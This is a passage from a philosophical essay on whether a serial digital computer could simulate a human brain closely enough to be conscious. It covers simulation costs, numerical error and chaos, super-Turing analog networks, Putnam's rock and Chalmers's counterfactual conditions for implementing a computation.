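The machine stores a rule for each unit and applies it only to the state that actually occurs. If a different state had occurred, the machine would have applied the same rule to that state, with about the same amount of work. Being able to respond to states that don't occur takes up memory for the rules but adds very little calculation.

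A simulator can do without some of that memory. One technique in CerebroSim recreates a synapse, the connection between two neurons, from a formula whenever a signal has to cross it. The formula always gives the same synapse with the same strength, so the program doesn't have to store it between signals. If no signal crosses a synapse during a run, the program never creates that synapse, though the formula would have produced it if a signal had needed to cross. This makes no difference to the computation, but a defender of the physical reading may well ask whether the counterfactual channel is really there.

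Feedback doesn't add to the number of calculations either. According to Stanford's *Neurogrid*, a page about a computer that the university built to simulate the cortex, about half of the connections between visual areas carry signals back to earlier areas. In the two-table procedure, a backward connection is another entry in the list of values to read, and it takes as many calculations as a forward one. The total depends on how many connections there are and how often the machine has to update them.

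To estimate that number for a human brain, we need the number of synapses. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, put it at about 10¹⁵, or a 1 followed by 15 zeros, whereas Feng and colleagues use 10¹⁴. A fairly fine simulation takes steps of a tenth of a millisecond, which is 10,000 steps for each second of simulated time, the time that passes in the model. If the machine updates every synapse at every step, one simulated second requires

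(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × 10⁴ steps = 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ synaptic updates.

A single processor making a billion updates a second would take about 30 to 300 years to simulate one second of Simone's life. Simplicio's clerk, making one update a second, would need at least twice the present age of the universe.

This estimate is too high for a well-written program, because in a simple model a synapse changes little until the neuron before it fires. In the least active of Lu and colleagues' runs, neurons fired about 7 times a second. At that rate, a program that skips idle synapses does about 1,400 times fewer synaptic updates. It still has to update 86 billion neurons at every step, but the single processor's total falls to between 18 and 91 days.

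### Why one processor is slow

The delay occurs because one processor does the work of many units. In a network of a thousand units, all of them change during a single tick, but a serial machine has to make a thousand calculations before it can simulate the next tick. If each calculation took as long as a unit takes to change, the simulation would run a thousand times slower than the network.

Electronic processors make up for some of this because they are much faster than neurons, which work on a scale of milliseconds. But the values a calculation needs may be far apart in memory, and the Neurogrid page points out that moving them through the central processor takes a good deal of time and energy. Stanford concluded that this put simulations of the whole cortex out of reach for ordinary computers. Larger machines have since run networks of that size, although moving data remains one of the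 main uses of their time and energy.

This problem is much worse for a Turing machine, because it has to move along its tape one square at a time, while an ordinary computer can go straight to any place in its memory. Suppose each synapse takes 100 squares, roughly enough to record which neurons it joins and how strongly. At the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses, the tape would have 10¹⁶ squares in use. If each of the 10¹⁸ updates required one pass over all of them, a simulated second would take 10³⁴ moves. At a billion moves a second, the machine would need more than 20 million times the age of the universe to finish.

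A better arrangement of the tape would shorten many of the trips. There is also a general limit on how much using a single tape can slow the computation. A standard result in the theory of computation is that a machine with one tape needs at most roughly the square of the number of steps that a machine with several tapes needs. The square of an enormous number is far larger but still finite, so the machine would eventually finish.

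### The largest simulations so far

Since 2024, several groups have simulated networks as large as a human brain or cortex, or smaller networks in much greater detail. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany have shown that their JUPITER supercomputer can run a network the size of the human cortex. The Allen Institute's *one of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The mouse simulation has far fewer neurons but models each one in more detail.

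| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple | 14,012 graphics processors |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysically detailed | 145,728 linked computers |
| Cortex-sized network on JUPITER (2025) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | Thousands of graphics processors |
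| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple | 18,432 linked computers |

A simple neuron here adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires and resets when its voltage crosses a threshold. Lu and colleagues' simulation, the Digital Brain, needed 65 seconds of machine time for each simulated second when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. Feng and colleagues report that the main part of their CerebroSim calculation took a little under 50 minutes, but they don't say how much simulated time it covered, so there is no comparable figure.

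Simulations of small networks can run much faster than the tissue they represent. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites neuroAIx, a system that runs a model of a small piece of cortex 20 times faster than real time.

Wang and Aimone note that Lu and colleagues simulated roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses with roughly a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine, which can do at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. CerebroSim has since simulated twice as many synapses. Wang and Aimone conclude that today's largest computers have nearly enough power to model every synapse, but this only holds for simple models. Learning, random variation at each synapse and the branching shapes of real neurons could all enormously increase the computing power needed, and they say they can only speculate about how much.

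### A network the size of a brain

None of these simulations reproduces an actual person's brain, and having the right number of neurons doesn't make a model accurate. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist whom Tangermann quotes, says researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but can't simulate the brain itself.

Lu and colleagues based their network on scans of one of the researchers. The scans gave the amount of grey matter in each small region and the likely connections between regions, but not the wiring of individual neurons. They also couldn't distinguish pathways that carry signals forward from those that carry them back, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in feedback. The model left out learning and the time signals take to travel, and its neurons averaged at most about 1,000 synapses each, while a real neuron may have 10,000.

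At rest, the model's simulated blood-oxygen signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with those measured in the scanned brain, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit those same signals. They did this with a smaller version of 200 million neurons, and the version with 86 billion neurons drew its settings from the distributions they found.

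In a harder test, the person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. This time the researchers fitted only the input to the primary visual area and let the model produce the activity elsewhere. The average correlation across the brain fell to about 0.5, with 0.37 in the structures beneath the cortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. The researchers also used the model's activity to predict the person's ratings, and over 30 trials the predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings. So the model captured something about how activity spreads, but it wouldn't give Simone's answers.

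CerebroSim includes signal delays, but its synapses never change. The program picks their strengths and delays at random from a chosen range. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the measurements from brain scanners. They attribute much of the general difficulty to a lack of data, since no existing method records individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together.

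These failures don't support premise 4. A parallel machine with 86 billion processors, one for each neuron, would also get wrong answers if it lacked the same information about Simone's synapses, because it would be running the wrong network.

### What a serial machine can't do quickly

All four of the large simulations ran on highly parallel computers, so they don't directly demonstrate what a serial machine can do. But a single processor could in principle do the work of all the others in turn. For Lu and colleagues' quietest run, one graphics processor with enough memory would take 14,012 times 65 seconds, or about ten and a half days, to simulate each second, ignoring the extra time for moving data. A graphics processor does many calculations at once, so a strictly serial machine would take even longer.

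A strictly serial machine probably could not run such a simulation in real time. To do 10¹⁸ updates in a second, it would have to finish each one in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, during which light travels about 0.3 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Skipping the idle synapses helps, but light would still travel less than 500 nanometres per update, and the memory for a whole brain wouldn't fit in a space that small. A serial Simone therefore could not hold a conversation at normal speed. People would have to slow their questions to match her, or give her a simulated world that ran as slowly as she did.

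This restriction matters if consciousness depends on the actual speed of the process, as premise 3 might require. But it doesn't affect which states the simulation goes through or which answers Simone eventually gives. For networks with discrete states, the computational reading of premise 4 is false, because a serial machine with enough memory and time can compute everything the network does and everything it would have done with other inputs. The memory and time required limit how large a network anyone can run and determine how long they have to wait for the result.

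## What discrete steps lose of a continuous brain

The voltage across a neuron's membrane rises and falls smoothly, and the neuron can fire at any moment. A digital computer stores rounded numbers and changes them in steps. A serial machine can exactly simulate a network whose units are only ever 0 or 1, but the LessWrong commenter who thought step-by-step methods fail somewhere could still be right about the smooth processes in a brain.

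### One neuron in small steps

Scientists describe smooth change with differential equations, which give the rate at which something is changing at each moment. The simplest neuron models have just one. Let v be a neuron's voltage in millivolts above its resting level, and suppose that a steady input current would eventually bring it to 20. As the voltage rises, more charge leaks out, so the rise gets slower and slower:

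dv/dt = (20 − v) / 10 millivolts per millisecond.

Numerical integration follows an equation like this by treating the rate as constant over each short step. Euler's method, the simplest version, multiplies the present rate by the length of the step and adds that to the present value. If v starts at 0 and each step lasts 1 millisecond, the first rate is 2, so the new voltage is 2. At that voltage the rate is 1.8, so the next voltage is 3.8. The true values are about 1.90 and 3.63. Euler's method overshoots because the real rate falls during each step.

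Shorter steps reduce the error. After 10 milliseconds the exact voltage is 12.642, and Euler's method gives these results:

| Length of step | Number of steps | Voltage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 10 | 13.026 | 0.384 |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 100 | 12.679 | 0.037 |
| 0.01 milliseconds | 1,000 | 12.646 | 0.004 |

Steps ten times shorter make the error about ten times smaller. Other methods are more accurate, such as the midpoint method, which uses Euler's method to estimate the voltage halfway through each step and then applies the rate at that voltage to the whole step. In the first step, the estimated voltage is 1 and the rate is 1.9. With steps of 1 millisecond, the midpoint method's error after 10 milliseconds is only 0.013, and steps ten times shorter make it about a hundred times smaller.

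Firing times are also slightly off. If the neuron fires at 15 millivolts, it should fire after 13.86 milliseconds, but Euler's method with 0.1-millisecond steps gives 13.8 milliseconds.

For smoothly varying equations like this one, a short enough step will keep the error over a fixed period below any chosen limit above zero. In a network, the machine calculates every neuron's rate from the old voltages, as it does with discrete units. Rounding adds further error. An ordinary computer usually keeps about 16 significant digits, but a Turing machine can keep more by using more tape.

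### When small errors grow

Errors fade quickly in the single neuron. If two copies start 1 millivolt apart, they are only 0.37 millivolts apart after 10 milliseconds, because both are heading for 20. In a chaotic system, small differences grow instead. For as long as the gap between two copies stays small, it follows roughly

gap after time t = starting gap × e^(λt),

where e is about 2.718 and λ measures how fast the system magnifies differences. Large networks of model neurons can behave this way, and brains may too.

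To see what chaos demands of a computer, suppose that λ is 10 per second and that the quantities in the model are around 1 in size. These numbers are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of a brain. A gap then doubles about every 70 milliseconds, and in 10 seconds it grows by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. To keep the error below 0.001 after 10 seconds, the simulation needs a starting accuracy of

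0.001 / e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷.

That takes roughly 154 bits for each number. The usual 64-bit format has 53 bits of precision, which would last about 3 seconds. Euler's method would also need extremely short steps, so a programmer would choose a method whose error shrinks much faster as the steps get shorter.

Each further second of simulated time requires about 14 more bits per number, so an hour would take about 52,000 bits, or 6.5 kilobytes, per number. With one number for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, the total comes to 6.5 million terabytes. This is large but finite, so a Turing machine could store it on its tape.

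Nobody could measure Simone's brain that accurately, and it isn't clear that the later digits would mean anything. For a neuron with a plausible capacitance of 100 picofarads, one extra ion with a single charge changes the voltage by 1.6 millionths of a millivolt. An equation that treats voltage as perfectly smooth already leaves out the fact that charge comes in discrete units.

### Whether the exact path matters

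At the assumed rate of growth, the voltage difference made by one ion would reach a millivolt in about 1.3 seconds. Ions cross membranes partly at random, and synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. So if someone could reset Simone's biological brain to the same state and let it run again, it would probably take a different path. It would be strange to conclude that she was conscious only the first time.

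It therefore seems enough for a simulation to follow a path that the brain could have taken. This slightly changes simplicio's thought experiment, since the simulated Simone might phrase an answer differently from the biological one or think of something else to say, but the reductio doesn't depend on the two matching word for word.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) make a similar point about chaos in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*. A chaotic system's behaviour settles into a limited range of patterns, called an attractor. Weather is chaotic, so a tiny rounding error can ruin a forecast, but computer models still capture how hurricanes form and their size and speed. Klatzmann and Doerig ask why chaos would matter to consciousness when it doesn't matter to the formation of a hurricane. Someone might, for instance, test the prediction that people are conscious only in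 certain parts of the brain's attractor.

A simulation must still produce the right kind of path. With steps of 25 milliseconds, Euler's method takes the single neuron's voltage from 0 to 50, then to −25, then to 87.5, and the swings keep growing, while the real voltage approaches 20. A bad simulation can get the whole character of a system wrong, and chaos does not justify that error.

Kanai and Ma argue for approximation mathematically. They suppose that a difference in experience is never more than some constant L times the difference in the organisation that experience depends on. If a simulation's organisation is within ε of the brain's, its experience is within Lε of the brain's. This follows directly from the assumption, so the argument depends on whether the assumption is true. If tiny physical differences could produce large differences in experience, a simulation would have to reproduce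 those tiny physical differences too. But a noisy brain constantly undergoes tiny physical changes, and it would be surprising if each one dramatically changed a person's experience.

A computer can't always work out a system's long-run statistics, such as the share of time the system spends in each part of its range. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) cites a proof that these statistics are uncomputable for some one-dimensional systems with computable rules. It then proves that a small amount of random noise makes the statistics computable.

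*Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) describes how to calculate the statistics of a noisy system by building a table of the chances of moving from each state to every other, then multiplying the table by itself until the results settle. The memory needed grows very slowly with the number of digits required. But this bound assumes a fixed number of dimensions, and with ten possible values for each of 86 billion neurons, the table would be far too large to store. In practice, one would run the model with random numbers instead. The theorem shows that noise, which people often cite as a difference between brains and computers, can make a system easier to compute.

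### Watt's governor

Some people think that cognition is not a kind of computation, however accurately a computer can model it. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for this possibility in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example is the governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a constant speed.

James Watt's governor regulates the speed of a steam engine using a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing outward, which partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The arm angle and the engine speed affect each other continuously, and no part of the device stores a measurement or carries out a list of instructions. An engineer could instead build a governor as a computer that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired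 speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Van Gelder suggested that the brain, body and surroundings might interact continuously, as Watt's governor and the engine do.

This feedback has no discrete steps, but a computer can simulate it by numerically integrating the equations for the arms and the engine. Van Gelder could accept that, just as astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit without supposing that the planet is calculating anything. His claim is about what cognition is and how best to explain it, so it doesn't support the computational reading of premise 4.

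Van Gelder's argument might support the physical reading if consciousness consists of continuous coupling like that between the arms and the engine. But an engineer could replace the arms with a fast enough computer, and the engine would run just as steadily. As with the ball-and-disk integrator and the pebbles, the question is whether consciousness depends on the process or only on the result. Van Gelder's argument doesn't settle this, because it concerns cognition in general, much of which may be unconscious.

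### Numbers with endless digits

A direct challenge to Turing machines comes from the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, describes a network in which each unit has a value between 0 and 1. At each tick, the new value of unit i is

xᵢ(t+1) = σ(Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ).

Here the x's on the right are the old values of the units, the u's are inputs, and a, b and c are fixed numbers called weights. The function σ changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

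What the network can compute depends on what kind of numbers its weights are. With whole numbers, it can compute only what a finite automaton can, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. With fractions, it has the power of a Turing machine. With arbitrary real numbers, whose digits may go on forever without a pattern, it can compute things that no Turing machine can. According to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols in exponential time, which may grow by a constant factor with each extra symbol.

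The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. Once every computer program is numbered, there is a real number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no Turing machine can compute all those digits. A network with that number as a weight can extract them one at a time instead of computing them.

Siegelmann explains the network's power by comparing it to a Turing machine with an adviser that supplies extra bits, which depend only on the length of the input. A serial machine with the same endless digits already on its tape could use them too, so processing one step at a time isn't what limits an ordinary computer. Even if Siegelmann is right about brains, their advantage lies in the numbers they contain and has little to do with feedback or with units changing together.

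Siegelmann answers the objection that nobody can build a weight with infinite precision by pointing out that planets move according to the exact values of their masses, whether or not anyone can measure them. That is a fair reply, but she also accepts that replacing the constants with fractions would give similar behaviour over a finite time, and that the exact values matter to what happens over an infinite time. Simone's life is finite, and over a fixed number of ticks only a limited number of a weight's digits can affect her answers.

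Noise is a more serious problem for the theory. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied networks whose values shift slightly at random after each tick. The network had to give the right answer with a probability at least a fixed margin above one half. They proved that an arbitrarily small amount of any reasonable kind of noise reduces such a network to the power of a finite automaton, even with real-valued weights and unlimited time. Roughly, noise blurs nearby values together, so the network can reliably distinguish only a limited number of states.

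The proof covers networks of spiking neurons, networks that mix continuous and discrete values, and noise that affects many units at once. Maass and Sontag found that some common kinds of noise are even more damaging. With Gaussian noise, which is usually small but occasionally large, a network can't reliably detect whether a string began with a 0 if the string can be any length. Noise can erase the network's memory of the first symbol each time it reads another.

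*Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's group, responds to this by describing a network that tosses a coin whose probability of landing heads is a real number with endless digits. The other units receive only heads or tails, but the network can do more than a Turing machine because it can estimate the probability from the tosses and use its digits.

But this is very slow. Learning a probability to 20 binary digits takes about a trillion tosses, and each further digit takes about four times as many. The probability must also stay fixed to that accuracy throughout, which is unlikely in a living synapse because it changes with use, temperature and chemistry. *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* takes the possibility of super-Turing brains seriously but acknowledges that noise limits the precision of analog hardware. Siegelmann's theorem shows what an ideal network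 could do, but unless brains are exempt from that limit, it gives little reason to think that a brain does it.

### Physics that the model leaves out

A simulation can also fail simply because its model omits something important. Adrian Thompson demonstrated this in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), using a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. He wanted the chip to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone.

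Thompson used a program to find the circuit instead of designing it himself. The program tried random arrangements on the actual chip, kept the ones that did best, and combined and altered them to make the next generation. He gave the chip no clock, the regular pulse that normally keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step. After thousands of generations, the program had found a circuit that used a tangle of feedback loops to tell the tones apart.

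Some of the cells had no designed pathway to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They were evidently influencing their neighbours through some analog effect that the chip's designers never intended anyone to use. A simulation that treated every cell as an ideal logic gate, connected only by the official wiring, would have left out that effect and could easily have given the wrong answers.

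This is a good reason to distrust a simple model of a brain, because evolution also built brains without regard for tidy engineering. The large simulations whose neurons just add up their inputs may be missing such physics. But nothing about the chip suggests that its physics is impossible to simulate. A more detailed model could include the changing voltages inside the cells and the stray effects between them. Simplicio allowed for this by imagining a computer that simulates Simone atom by atom if necessary.

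Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, describes a view on which brains are like Thompson's chip throughout. He and Jaan Aru call it biological computationalism. They think brain computation has three distinctive properties:

- It is hybrid. Neurons fire in discrete events, but they do so amid smoothly changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and each process affects the other.
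- Its scales are inseparable. Ion channels, the branches of neurons, circuits and whole-brain activity all shape one another, so there is no point at which the program ends and the hardware begins.
- It depends on metabolism. The brain has a limited supply of energy, which affects what it can represent, how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

None of these properties stops a computer from calculating what a brain does. The single neuron with a firing threshold is already a small hybrid system, since its voltage changes smoothly until it fires. Inseparable scales mean that a simulation may have to include very fine detail, which could require an enormous amount of computation. A simulation can also track a simulated energy supply.

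But Milinkovic writes that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate", and he thinks a conscious machine may need the same sort of physical organisation. Whether a computer can get the right results isn't his and Aru's main concern. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) replies that the two researchers haven't fully shown why consciousness should consist of these features of the brain. They may just be how consciousness happens to work in living things. Milinkovic and Aru point to the unity of experience and its coherence over time, but other theories try to explain those too.

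Klatzmann and Doerig argue that if biology lets a brain process information in ways that no digital machine can match, somebody should be able to name the ability and show that people lose consciousness without it. They note that researchers have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals along their branches, for instance, but haven't shown that a machine couldn't do the same. If biology gives a brain no such ability, a machine could produce all the same reports, and they argue that no experiment could then show that the machine was unconscious. They concede that it might be unconscious anyway, so their argument is only a reason not to be confident that it is.

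Electric fields between neurons are a specific example of something a model might omit. A neuron's currents slightly change the voltage of the fluid around it, which can affect other neurons without a synapse. If a current I enters the fluid, the change in voltage at a distance r is approximately

I / (4πsr),

where s is how well the fluid conducts electricity. With a typical conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, one nanoampere changes the voltage a tenth of a millimetre away by about 3 millionths of a volt. One neuron therefore has very little effect, but thousands acting together can have much more. In *Ephaptic Coupling of Cortical Neurons* (2011), Anastassiou and colleagues reported that fields could influence when a neuron fired even though they shifted its voltage by less than half a millivolt.

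A simulator can include these effects by storing the strength of the field at many points in the brain and letting each neuron respond to the field around it. This adds a lot of calculation, but the equations are well known. But Johnjoe McFadden's theory places consciousness in the electromagnetic field itself. Chandaria and colleagues point out that ordinary computers would then be the wrong kind of physical system, because engineers design them to suppress stray fields between components. On this theory, the computer would not be conscious even if the simulated field affected every simulated neuron correctly.

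### Physics that no computer could follow

The computational reading would be true if the brain relied on a physical process that no Turing machine could simulate even approximately. Quantum mechanics in its standard form doesn't provide one. An ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities in a quantum system to any desired accuracy, although the work may grow exponentially with the system's size. A quantum computer may be much faster, but it can't solve any problem that a Turing machine couldn't solve given enough time and memory.

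Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that conscious moments occur when quantum states collapse in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, through a process involving gravity. Penrose suspects that this process isn't computable. His main argument is that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed set of rules could prove, but critics reply that mathematicians make mistakes and can't be sure their own reasoning is consistent. If Penrose is right about the physics, a digital Simone might fail in ways that no extra memory or precision could fix. Kanai and Ma note that another kind of machine might still succeed by using the same physics. No experiment has yet found a non-computable process in a neuron or anywhere else.

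## Counterfactual behaviour: what a simulation has and a recording lacks

A simulation of Simone's brain and a recording of that simulation go through the same states, so nobody could tell them apart by watching a single run. They differ in what they would do if something changed. Under Premise 2, consciousness depends on this difference because it requires readiness to respond to inputs that do not occur. To judge the premise, we need to know what this readiness is and which systems have it.

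### Changing the input and changing the parts

A system's counterfactual behaviour is what it would do if its input or an internal state were different. Changing the input, for example by showing a different picture, leaves the system itself alone. Changing an internal state requires an intervention, which can be rough, like a magnetic pulse over V5, or precise, like overwriting one number in a simulation.

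It also matters what one measures afterwards. Kanai and Ma define the counterfactual role of a state as a function:

(intervention, future inputs, parts measured) → readings of those parts over time.

Two systems have the same counterfactual behaviour if we can match up their states, inputs, interventions and parts so that matching cases always give matching readings. If we allow no interventions and measure only the system's output, the definition covers only input-output behaviour. Kanai and Ma used that narrower version in an earlier theory. They now consider it incomplete as an account of what matters to consciousness, because it treats a system with complicated internal workings as equivalent to a lookup table that gives the same outputs.

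### The circuit with a different input

The two-unit circuit follows the rules next x = y and next y = x XOR u, where u is the input and x is also the output. When the input stayed at 1, the circuit went from (0,0) to (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and back to (0,0). Suppose somebody recorded those five states.

Suppose the circuit runs again, but the input changes to 0 for one tick when the circuit reaches (1,1). Unit x still copies y, but unit y now copies x instead of taking the opposite value, so the circuit stays at (1,1). A simulation applies the same rules to the new input and also gives (1,1), while the recording moves on to its next entry, (1,0).

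Someone watching only the output wouldn't notice a difference yet, because x is 1 in both cases. At the next tick, with the input back at 1, the circuit goes to (1,0) while the recording goes to (0,0). The output takes an extra tick to respond because the input affects x only through y.

The circuit and the recording also respond differently to an intervention. If someone sets y to 0 when the circuit is at (1,1) and the input is 1, the circuit goes to (0,0). The recording's next entry is still (1,0), no matter how someone changes the entry before it.

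A lookup table of outputs is harder to distinguish from the circuit. It lists every sequence of inputs the circuit could receive and the output the circuit would give at the end of each sequence, so it would pass any test that involved only inputs and outputs. But it has no part that does what y does, so there is nothing to set to 0. Somebody could call one of its entries "y", but as Kanai and Ma point out, that would only be a label unless the entry had the same role in the table's own workings as y has in the circuit.

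The table also grows very quickly, because each tick doubles the number of possible input histories. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, histories of length 20, and including the shorter ones, the table needs 2,097,150 entries. The circuit needs rules for only eight combinations of x, y and u, because its present state contains everything about the past that affects its future. By 270 ticks, the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. In a brain simulation with steps of a tenth of a millisecond, 270 ticks would cover only 27 milliseconds. Even that assumes the brain has a single on-off input, when the optic nerve alone has about a million fibres.

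Using a lookup table does not in itself disqualify a system. A machine could store x and y in separate places, look up their next values in a table with eight rows, and respond correctly to every input and every intervention. A Turing machine's own rules are a table of this sort.

A simulation can also leave something out. Suppose a programmer assumes that the input is always 1 and writes the second rule as "next y = the opposite of x". This program really does calculate each state from the last, and it responds correctly if somebody changes x or y. It just ignores the input. Starting from (1,1), the systems compare as follows:

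| System | Input stays at 1 | Input is 0 for one tick | Someone sets y to 0, input stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| Recording | (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Lookup table of outputs | Outputs 1, then 0 | Outputs 1, then 1 | No y to set |
| Simulation without u | (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| Faithful simulation | (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) |

The recording keeps the least of the brain's counterfactual behaviour and the faithful simulation keeps all of it. The lookup table and the incomplete simulation are harder to rank, because the lookup table gets every response to the input right and the incomplete simulation gets the interventions right. For brains, though, a decent but incomplete model would usually keep more of what matters, since its neurons affect one another. Lu and colleagues' Digital Brain, for example, is incomplete because it leaves out learning. It can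 respond to a new picture, but showing it the picture a hundred times wouldn't change the strength of its synapses.

### The wind-up comparison

According to the LessWrong reply, a simulation has fewer degrees of freedom than a real mind, just as a wind-up system has fewer than a simulation. In the circuit, x, y and u can vary independently, which gives three degrees of freedom and eight possible combinations. A faithful simulation stores x and y and receives u, so it has the same three degrees of freedom and handles all eight combinations. The only thing that varies in the recording is its position in the list.

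So the comparison is right about recordings and partly right about incomplete models, since the simulation without u has two degrees of freedom and the circuit has three. But it is wrong about a faithful simulation, which has as many degrees of freedom as the model it runs. If the model has fewer than Simone's brain, the programmer can add the missing variables. A recording can't be repaired in a similar way, because adding recordings of what would have happened with other inputs only turns it into a lookup table.

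Counting can also mislead. In the wind-up brain described on LessWrong, each artificial neuron follows its own log. The brain still has all its parts, and an engineer could stop any one of them, but the others would carry on unchanged because no part influences another. A faithful simulation retains the influence between parts, in the sense that changing one stored value changes the later values of others. Someone who takes premise 4 in the physical sense can accept this and still doubt that stored values are the right sort of parts.

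### Putnam's rock

A commenter on simplicio's post *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* asked what makes something a "causal implementation" of an algorithm rather than a video replay. A system implements a computation if it actually carries it out, not merely if someone can describe it as doing so. Computational functionalists need this distinction because if everything implemented every computation, their view would imply that everything is conscious.

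The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that everything does, or at least that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument in detail. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that has no input and alternates between two states, A and B. The argument has three steps:

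1. Radiation and gravity from outside constantly affect the rock, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.
2. Define a new state, a, which the rock is in whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇. Define another, b, for s₂, s₄ and s₆.
3. Let a stand for A and b for B. The rock has now gone through ABABABA, as the automaton would.

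The same trick works for the two-unit circuit. If we let s₁ and s₅ stand for (0,0), s₂ for (0,1), s₃ for (1,1) and s₄ for (1,0), the rock has gone through the same sequence of states as the circuit did in its first run. A long enough list of such assignments could match the rock's states to an afternoon of Simone's life.

One could reasonably object that the labels supply the whole computation. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive whole numbers would do as well as the rock, because the mapping only lists the steps of the computation. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what a real implementation has that the list lacks. We could require states more natural than "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would settle the matter.

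### What a real implementation needs

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened. If a system implements an automaton that goes from A to B, and the physical states a and b correspond to A and B, then the system would go from a to b however it came to be in a. The rock fails this test because a slightly different draught or ray of light could have sent it into some other state. It also fails for states that the automaton didn't reach. If the automaton's rules include a step from an unreached state C to D, something in the rock has to correspond to C and lead reliably to whatever corresponds to D. Putnam's mapping assigns nothing to C because it reproduces only a trace, the list of states from one run.

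The demand for reliability also applies to the paper Simone. A clerk who might get bored and leave, as one of simplicio's commenters imagined, doesn't reliably take the paper from one state to the next. But if the clerk is dependable, Chalmers's conditions give no reason to dismiss the paper Simone. Chalmers accepts, in discussing Searle's Chinese room, that marks on paper can stand in the right counterfactual relations to one another, just as silicon chips or neurons can.

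Chalmers then shows that his first two requirements are easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With its input fixed at 0, the two-unit circuit swaps x and y at every tick, so (0,0) and (1,1) never change, while (0,1) and (1,0) alternate. Three dial positions can stand for these three possibilities, and the clock can keep track of the alternation. With the right labels, the clock and dial go from any state to the correct next one. Chalmers proves that any such object implements every automaton without input.

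He concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Their states follow one another in fixed sequences, whereas a person's next state depends on what happens to them. He writes that a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same states as he does over his life, but it wouldn't be a cognitive system, because cognition requires being able to function in more than one way.

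Adding inputs rules out the rock, but still counts some systems as implementing automata when they shouldn't qualify. Suppose a machine records every input it receives. Each input history leaves a different record, so we can label each record with the state the automaton would reach after that history. These labels remain correct whatever the next input is. With a dial to cover other starting states, the machine implements any automaton that gives the same outputs as the machine. Chalmers's example is a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. A device that always outputs zero would implement this program if it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs. Similarly, any two people who behaved alike would count as mentally alike if they carried video cameras and dials.

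To avoid this result, he requires each part of the computation to correspond to a different physical region, and the regions to affect one another as the rules specify, for every combination of values. The two-unit circuit, for example, needs one region for x and another for y, and the value in the y region must determine the next value in the x region.

The record of inputs fails because it has no separate x and y. Giving each part its own record doesn't help. If we combine an x record from one history with a y record from another, the next x should depend on the y record, but the x record only adds the latest input. Separate records work only if every part copies the records of all the parts at every step, which makes the records grow exponentially. With three parts, each record is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after 100 steps. For a system with as many parts as a brain, the records would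 be too large to fit in the universe within a fraction of a second of simulated life.

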